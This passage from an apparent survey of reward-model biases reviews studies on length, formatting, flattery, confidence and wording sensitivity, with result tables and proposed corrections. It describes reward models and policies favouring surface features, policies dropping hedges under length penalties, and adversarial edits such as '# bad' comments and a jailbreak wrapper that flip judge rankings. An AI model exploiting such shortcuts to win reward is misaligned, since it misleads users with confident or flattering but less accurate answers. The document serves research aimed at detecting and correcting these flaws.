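Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a simpler version of this test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to strengthen the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. In the jargon test, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models trained on the same public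 dataset.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. For lists they disagreed on only about 15 percent and chose the list about as often as people did, so their preference for lists was mostly legitimate. With 100 pairs per feature, each feature's rate could be off by up to ten points. The vague answers also leave out specific facts, so they differ in content as well as form.

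### How a weak tendency becomes a rule

The training data contained the same tendencies in a milder form. Bharadwaj's team examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer had a list, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

A network that could detect only lists would minimize the ranking loss by scoring every list log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points higher than plain prose. It would add these points for any prompt, even a request for a letter of condolence. The equivalent bonus for jargon would be only 0.18 points, but that is enough to decide the order of two answers with the same content. The network would always rank the one with jargon higher, although it predicts that only 54.4 percent of people would prefer it.

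This difference between a probability and a choice explains part of the gap between models and people. It can't explain all of it, because in the rewritten pairs the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36 on average).

A real network uses many features at once, and training gives each one the weight that, combined with the others, best predicts the labels. If labels depended only on content and the network could assess content perfectly, length would get no weight. Suppose instead that the correct answer is always preferred, that it is the longer one in 60 percent of pairs, and that the network can't detect which answer is correct. The average loss is then lowest when the network scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. This lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, but no other feature available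 to the network lowers it at all. The network will then misrank every pair in which the correct answer is shorter.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern when they tracked the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from those pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive margin and the shorter one in pairs with a large negative margin, which the model confidently ranked wrong. The uneven gradient sizes described earlier may add to the effect, if pairs with an obvious difference in form also have hidden states that are far apart.

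### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains StackExchange answers ranked by votes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions that made it worse, so nobody had to judge which was better. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

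| Dataset | Share of pairs in which the longer answer wins | Ordinary training | Length-balanced data | Mismatched pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

WebGPT has the weakest tendency towards long answers but the strongest correlation between score and length. These findings are compatible because correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length. If a model has learned little else, the correlation will be high even if the model's bonus for length is small.

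The team balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This removed the correlation in two datasets, but accuracy fell in all three, and on WebGPT it dropped almost to chance. The smaller training sets may explain some of the loss. It worked better to add pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred answer to a different prompt. These pairs train the model to favor answers that fit the prompt, and they reduced the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy.

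The same paper also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language model judges preferred these policies to the starting ones in 56, 59 and 64 percent of comparisons on the three datasets. Policies trained with the learned reward models were preferred in 58, 58 and 63 percent. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy was preferred in only 48, 57 and 52 percent of comparisons.

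Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths. Each problem had a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), and the researchers used a language model to lengthen the correct one to about 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance on the original pair but often picked the correct solution once it was long. Several newer models ranked the correct solution above the wrong one less often when it was wordy. A reward model can reasonably prefer the short version of a correct solution, but it shouldn't prefer a wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

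*ODIN* (2024) deals with length by giving the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and applying the ranking loss to their sum. An extra loss term pushes the length output to correlate with the number of words and the quality output not to. After training, developers discard the length output and use the quality output as the reward. Policies trained on this reward had a better trade-off between quality and wordiness under two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax.

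Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model instead. They average the hidden states of wordy correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. Before the final layer computes the score, they replace the hidden state h with h − (p · h)p, which removes its component along p. This changes the score w · h + b by −(p · h)(w · p), so the correction has no effect when w is perpendicular to p. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. In best-of-64 selection on maths problems, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

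A correction for length can look successful over all prompts together and still distort comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues re-tested an earlier method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Over all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than the original ones. The two results can differ because scores depend on the prompt as well as the answer. In *Poolwise* (2026), 53 percent of the variation in the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model lay between prompts.

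### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a program can strip it out and leave the words alone. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected 200 answers for each of six features, removed the feature, and counted how often a judge preferred the original. They tested several kinds of judge:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
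|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, generative | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise model, reads both answers together | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX, discriminative | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias, discriminative | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
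| ArmoRM, discriminative, several criteria | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, implicit | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

The paper treats 50 percent as unbiased. Nobody collected human preferences for these pairs, so the 68.5 percent for lists might match human taste. The figures near 100 percent for bold type and the 15 percent for emojis are harder to defend. In Chatbot Arena votes, people also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did.

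OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several known biases, but that data didn't address formatting. The preference for bold text weakened, while the preference for lists grew from 68.5 to 84 percent.

Next the team measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. A reward model trained on pairs in which no answer had the feature chose lists 51 percent of the time. Then they added a few pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, the model chose lists 71.5 percent of the time, and at 0.7 percent the figure rose to 77.5 percent. For bold text, 0.7 percent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 percent. The whole dataset had 71,600 pairs, so at most about 500 were enough. But these pairs are unusually effective for training, because the two answers differ in nothing else and the network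 can lower its loss on them only by scoring the feature higher.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two outputs to formatting, replacing the word count with a count of bold words or list items. At first, correcting for bold text lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section from 98.3 to 84.2 percent. Bold text is rare, so many training batches contained none, and a correlation computed on such a batch is meaningless. They then grouped the pairs that contained the feature into batches and left the correlation term out of all other batches. In the table, the first two columns give the share of formatted versions preferred, and the others give accuracy on RewardBench without the pairs that formatting could decide.

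| Training | Bold | List | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| All pairs with bold text or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Second output for bold text and lists | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the formatted answers reduces the bias just as well, but it removes 57 percent of the pairs and makes the model worse at everything else. The second output avoids this problem, but it only works for features that a program can count, so it can't be used for flattery.

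### Agreement and confidence

Reward models learn to favor flattery partly from the human labels they are trained on. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a simple statistical model to these features, and it correctly predicted the human choice on 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

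Three years later, Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and added the user's guess to the prompt. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the guess.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong guess | Follows a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
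| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The right-hand column should be 100 percent, because each model already ranked the correct answer first and the user has now confirmed it. The DeBERTa model stopped ranking the correct answer first in 40 percent of these cases, so many of its errors must come from rankings that change with any change to the prompt, and only some from deference. The Allen Institute's model almost never changed its choice when the user was right, but switched to the wrong answer more than half the time when the user was wrong.

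Bharadwaj and colleagues found that flattering language was less of a problem for their reward models, which chose the flattering version about as often as people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. A reward model can favor responses that praise a question without favoring ones that endorse a wrong answer, and vice versa.

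Confident wording also raises scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Deleting a direction from the hidden state, the method also used for length, reduced this bias in every model and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1 percent. A related correction gave mixed results when answers came with a label of low, medium or high confidence. The correlation between the confidence a model favoured and its own correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, probably because the deleted direction also contained useful information about certainty.

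The method did not work for agreement with the user. Whenever it made a model less willing to follow the user's wrong guesses, the model also followed fewer correct ones or got worse in some other way. Sharma's team had some success with adding a dialogue before the prompt in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 then selected more truthful answers in best-of-N.

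### The loss, the data or the annotators

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute these shortcuts to Bradley–Terry training itself. Their argument has three steps. A label records which answer won but not why, so the model must infer the reason from patterns in similar pairs. The loss is averaged over the whole dataset, so if many winning answers are detailed or polite, the model learns to reward detail and politeness everywhere. And because the model scores an answer without reasoning about it, it relies on visible substitutes, such as how detailed a solution is rather than whether it is correct. They conclude that these models suit only qualities that matter in almost all cases and are visible on the surface.

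The labels don't include reasons, which would affect any method trained on them. A generative judge that earns a reward for each correct verdict learns from the same single bit per pair. Wang and colleagues show that such judges often pick the right answer for bad reasons. They compared the judges' reasoning with critiques written by people and found flaws behind 44 percent of the correct verdicts from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way, and 26 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

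The point about averages is right, but it doesn't explain which features a model will favour. Zhang's injected pairs are the best evidence on that question, because a tiny change in the data produced a strong preference for lists while the loss and the network stayed the same. FsfairX and Zephyr also differ widely on bold text, although both learned from pairs through a Bradley–Terry loss. GPT-4 Turbo, which has no score head, preferred all six kinds of formatting. That doesn't fully rule out the loss as a cause, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback too, and GPT-4 may have picked up the preferences of a reward model.

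Annotators contribute to these shortcuts, for example by rewarding agreement, but shortcuts can also arise without them. Nobody chose between the answers in RLCD, yet the reward model trained on them strongly favoured length. A reward model can also learn a shortcut from correct labels. Jargon was slightly more common among the winning answers in Bharadwaj's training sample, but people tended to reject it when it was the only difference between two answers. Perhaps the better answers in the sample happened to be more technical.

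The lack of reasoning is the most serious of the three criticisms, because a model that can't judge an answer's content can only go by its form. Benchmarks that set form against correctness can partly show how much this limits discriminative models in practice.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a benchmark, built from about 1,330 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. For chat, the team used a jailbreak to insert factual errors into otherwise good answers. For code and maths, it sampled many solutions to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

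Every answer comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are normal in the benchmark's terms, meaning that both answers have the same style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the three hard ones.

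One prompt asks about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to the incorrect version with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

In 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, one of the best, averaged 70.1 percent, and Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, averaged 69.5. On the hard comparisons, the leading models' accuracy was only 46.6 percent, which is below chance. If the 70.1 and 46.6 percent figures belong to the same model, it averaged about 82 percent on the other two kinds of comparison. However, the concise correct answers contain less information as well as less decoration. In chat, they have about 40 tokens, while the elaborate wrong answers have 400 to 490. The models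 may therefore score the wrong answer higher partly because it contains more information, most of it true, than the short correct one.

Better data has since brought a large improvement. The Skywork V2 model of the same size, trained with the plain ranking loss, averages 92.8 percent. Even if it were perfect on the easy and normal comparisons, its accuracy on the hard ones must be at least 78 percent. This contradicts the strong form of Wang's conclusion, because it shows that a discriminative model can learn to put correctness ahead of style, at least for errors of this kind. However, Fein and colleagues found that this V2 model, among others, undervalues wordy correct solutions, so length still affects its scores.

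### Scores without the prompt

A reward model that judged only form would hardly need the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested this by having reward models pick the best of 16 solutions to reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 66.1 percent without the question, just 0.4 points lower than with it. Shuffling the questions, so that solutions appeared under the wrong one, lowered accuracy more than any other change tested.

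The paper concludes that these models check whether a solution is consistent and don't really use the problem. Both results fit that conclusion, but the models may just not have needed the problem here. All 16 candidates answer the same question, so none is off topic, and a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. A person could often find the faulty one without seeing the question. The experiment does show that best-of-N results on maths are weak evidence of whether a model has understood what the user asked.

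Reward models do take the prompt into account, as tests with swapped prompts show. In *Poolwise*, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3 scored answers 3.16 points higher on average under their own prompt than under a random one. Scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but these constants cancel in the average when every prompt serves equally often as the right one and the wrong one. The margin fell to 0.51 when the researchers left out the marker that normally ends the answer, because the model has learned to gather the information it needs for scoring at that marker. A small formatting mistake in a developer's code could therefore make a good reward model almost insensitive to the prompt.

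### Training pairs that isolate a feature

Mismatched prompts are also useful in training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the human data. In causal pairs, a language model improves or worsens one quality of an answer that should matter, such as accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In neutral pairs, two answers are placed under a prompt unrelated to both and labeled a tie. Since neither answers the prompt, their remaining differences, such as length or tone, should not affect the score.

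Bharadwaj and colleagues used cruder pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward model's average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and barely changed its RewardBench score. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery.

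The method made things worse where there was little to correct. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people do, and flattery somewhat less than people do. In every added pair, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize it. Crome's ties fit the goal better because they train the model to ignore the feature.

### When one correction strengthens another shortcut

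Surface features tend to occur together, so removing one can make a policy rely more on the others. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the Skywork V2 reward model and a penalty for each token, the simplest remedy for length. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, dropped from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. A likely reason is that hedging adds words and also lowers the reward model's score, so a policy penalized for length drops it early.

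Flattery could increase in the same way. The team looked at 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users thought were at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But in the training experiment, the length penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy gave in to users.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that goes too far can all produce identical results on a benchmark, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the policy later writes, so the researchers recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting policies,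 and then measuring length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed, including ODIN, had measured how confident the policy's answers became.

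## Sensitivity to wording and preferences carried over from the base model

A reward model's score can depend on an answer's exact wording, even when rewording it wouldn't change the meaning, as well as on features that are easier to name, like length and tone. How accurately the model scores new wording depends on how it converts text into a number and on the language model it was built from.

### How one update spreads to other answers

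*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier studies found implicit reward models less accurate on new data than discriminative ones. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same ranking loss, so the two differed only in how they compute the score.

Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and only the final layer learns. In a discriminative model, one training pair moves the weights w in the direction h⁺ − h⁻, so the score of any other answer, with hidden state h, changes by

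η × (1 − σ(margin)) × h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here η is the learning rate, and the second factor is the weight from the worked example of the ranking loss. The words of the new answer affect its score only through h. If "yes" was preferred to "no" in training and the hidden state of "certainly" is close to that of "yes", the score of "certainly" rises too.

An implicit model computes its score from token probabilities, and its final layer has a separate row of weights for each token instead of a single w. If all answers are one token long, training it to rank "yes" above "no" changes only the rows for those two tokens. The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" then change by the same factor to keep the total at one, so the margin between them stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit model's accuracy never exceeds 50 percent on tokens that were absent from training.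 A discriminative model can rank these tokens correctly if the direction that best separates the training pairs also separates the new ones.

With longer answers, the implicit model can learn the opposite of what was intended. A token that also occurs in the preferred answer tends to raise a new answer's score, but a different token that would have fitted in the same place can lower the score, because alternative tokens compete for probability.

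### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The team first tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, this time training all the weights. Each preferred answer agreed, using one of four handwritten sentences, and each rejected answer disagreed. Both the discriminative and the implicit models ranked every pair correctly. When the team reworded the sentences, the discriminative models still did, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2 percent.

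That is far below chance, and the choice of paraphrases may have contributed. The reworded agreeing answers began with "My response would be", while two of the four disagreeing answers in training began with "My judgement". An implicit model that had learned to make "My" less likely as a first word would penalise the reworded agreeing answers. It would still be relying on tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a figure closer to 50 percent.

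A more realistic experiment used six language models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers. RewardMATH is another set of maths solutions.

| Test pairs | Discriminative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
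| UltraFeedback, answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The discriminative models did better than the implicit ones on every version of the familiar data. Paraphrasing lowered the two kinds' scores by almost the same amount (6.5 and 6.7 points), while translation into French lowered the discriminative models' scores by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3. Most of the gap therefore existed before any rewording. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to wording too, because the ordinary test answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. This is plausible, but the paraphrase results add little evidence for it. The implicit models did as well or better on maths and code, and the paper does not settle why.

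The team also tested other explanations for the gap, which remained when the discriminative model used the average hidden state of the whole answer and when the implicit model left out the comparison with its starting model. An experiment with graph puzzles gave evidence against the idea that implicit models do worse because they must also learn to write good answers.

The largest gap appeared after training on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model reached 97 percent on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the discriminative models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit ones 51.5. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in the RewardBench pairs in *reWordBench*. Every correct solution uses a typesetting command to put its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could rank all the pairs correctly from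 the formatting alone, so neither the discriminative models' 98.8 percent nor the implicit models' 73.7 percent in the table is good evidence of mathematical judgment.

### Rewording a benchmark

Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, made 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better. They tested seven discriminative reward models and three generative ones. The table shows the accuracy of three of these models before and after some of the changes.

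| Change | Skywork, 8B, discriminative | Skywork, 27B, discriminative | Skywork-Critic, 70B, generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75% | 83 → 68% | 92 → 82% |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | 90 → 75% | 83 → 70% | 92 → 79% |
| Keyboard typos in 30 percent of words | 91 → 87% | 83 → 66% | 92 → 90% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59% | 83 → 63% | 92 → 59% |
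| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91% | 85 → 82% | 93 → 92% |
| Answer formats swapped in the maths pairs | 95 → 73% | 91 → 71% | 97 → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of the correct program, "# good" after each line of the faulty one | 93 → 22% | 80 → 39% | 99 → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 93 → 15% | 80 → 49% | 99 → 49% |

The last two changes are designed to cause errors, and ordinary text rarely contains lookalike letters. The paraphrases matter most in practice because a policy writes fluent text and can phrase the same content in many ways. The paraphrases raised the 8-billion-parameter model's error rate from 9 to 25 percent.

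Some of that increase may come from the paraphrases themselves. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. In Razin's experiment, which used a different language model, 39 of 40 paraphrases checked by hand kept the meaning. But paraphrasing can keep the meaning of both answers and still remove a difference in clarity or style that made one better.

Generative judges had similar and sometimes worse problems. On safety prompts wrapped in one jailbreak text, the accuracy of another 70-billion-parameter judge fell from 91 to 8 percent, while that of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell only from 91 to 90. Eighteen of the 28 changes also moved the discriminative model that was most accurate on the original pairs out of first place.

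### Training for consistency

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. They trained on human ratings with regression instead of the ranking loss. If s is the rating of answer y and y′ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α set to 10. For comparison, they trained another model that simply treated the paraphrases as extra rated answers. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the changed ones.

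| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 93.0 → 80.8% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 → 54.1% | 67.5 → 54.6% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 79.8 → 72.6% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 85.2 → 67.0% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the losses in Chat and Chat-Hard but lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. Some drop in accuracy is expected, because a model that gave every answer the same score would avoid the penalty completely. On the changed pairs, the penalised model was the most accurate in three of the four categories.

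Oddly, the penalty helped least with paraphrases in two categories, Chat-Hard and Reasoning. With paraphrasing, the penalised model lost 6.4 points on Chat-Hard and the ordinary one lost 6.6, while on Reasoning the penalised model lost slightly more than the ordinary one. Most of the improvement in these categories was on kinds of changes that were not used in training. Perhaps the penalty makes the score less sensitive to small changes of any kind, without teaching the model much about synonyms.

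The penalised model also chose better answers. A language model judge preferred its results to the ordinary model's in up to 59 percent of comparisons across best-of-64 selection and training on the selected answers. When the team compared only answers of nearly equal length, the figures were 52 to 58 percent. A developer could add the same penalty to the ranking loss, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

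### Lower confidence in the same ranking

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten changes, five to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five to the answers. They measured how much each change lowered the probability σ(margin) that a model gives to the better answer, rather than accuracy, which changes only when the model reverses its ranking of a pair. Their effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

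On the chat prompts, synonyms and translation reduced confidence the most. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model built on Llama, the effect sizes were 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. If the drops follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means confidence fell on about 71 percent of the pairs. This model was still sensitive to wording even though its training data was carefully curated. Across all 26 models, scores were steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

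A drop in confidence can be justified. If a user writes in English and both answers come back in another language, the better one may be barely more useful than the worse one. A weak reward model can also look robust on this measure, because one whose probabilities start near 50 percent has little confidence to lose. The results also depend on the test. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which lost 15 points to paraphrases and 17 to typos in reWordBench, showed no significant loss of confidence from any of the ten changes here.

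Zang and colleagues then trained policies with ten of the reward models, five that had done well in their test and five that had done badly. They used each reward model to train one policy on clean prompts and another on altered prompts and answers, and GPT-5 compared the two. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in the test, the less often its second policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The team picked models from the two extremes, which makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison doesn't show which reward model produced the best policy, because GPT-5 only compared policies trained with the same reward model.

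### Scoring every one-word answer

Training a discriminative reward model on a pair of answers also changes its scores for other answers with similar hidden states, and pretraining mostly determines which hidden states are similar. The ensemble experiments showed that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more than those that share one. A reward model may therefore have preferences that come from its base model rather than from the training pairs.

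*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such preferences by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a question with no correct answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

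Two of the reward models came from the same developer. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based one to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence and insults, and the Llama-based one mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected, harmful answers in the training data, so the models learned to score the words themselves low. They did not test this explanation.

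Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After a correction for how positive or negative each word is, this held for two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, five when it asked for the greatest and eight when it asked for the worst. Language models learn how common words are during pretraining, but this should have no bearing on which answer is better.

The team compared the reward models with human rankings from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. A reward model and the human ranking put two random items in the same order about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 78 percent for two reward models. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a slightly different question, but some differences in ranking are too large for these factors to explain. "Black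 people" ranked around 200th out of more than 7,000 items for the visitors and around 6,600th on average for the models.

In this study, RewardBench rank explained most of the similarity between the ten models' scores, and the base model explained little more. But the study couldn't isolate the base model's influence from that of rank, because the three highest-ranked models all used Gemma and the next six all used Llama.

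### Love, freedom and the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

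When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based ones, since their own ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

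The same pattern was present before any reward training. The probabilities of agency and communion words differed in the same direction in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a small Gemma model and a small Llama model.

The team also compared the language models with a variant of the implicit reward. The plain log ratio of two models' probabilities is misleading for very rare tokens. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁸, the log ratio is 9.2, although neither would ever write it. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

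½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The meaningless token now scores almost zero. A word with a probability of 0.5 under Gemma and 0.2 under Llama would score −0.32. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

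### How much preference data narrows the gap

To test whether training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with the ranking loss, using the same settings and data for both. With 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data made the final difference smaller, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it.

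Other base models may need more data. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after training on the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, also differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 answer pairs. However, their developers had added a loss term to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

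In its own runs, the team trained a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged. Training the whole network might close the gap with less data, or the same data might change the model in other ways. The experiments show that the base model can matter even when the data is identical, but 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold.

### What one-word answers can tell us

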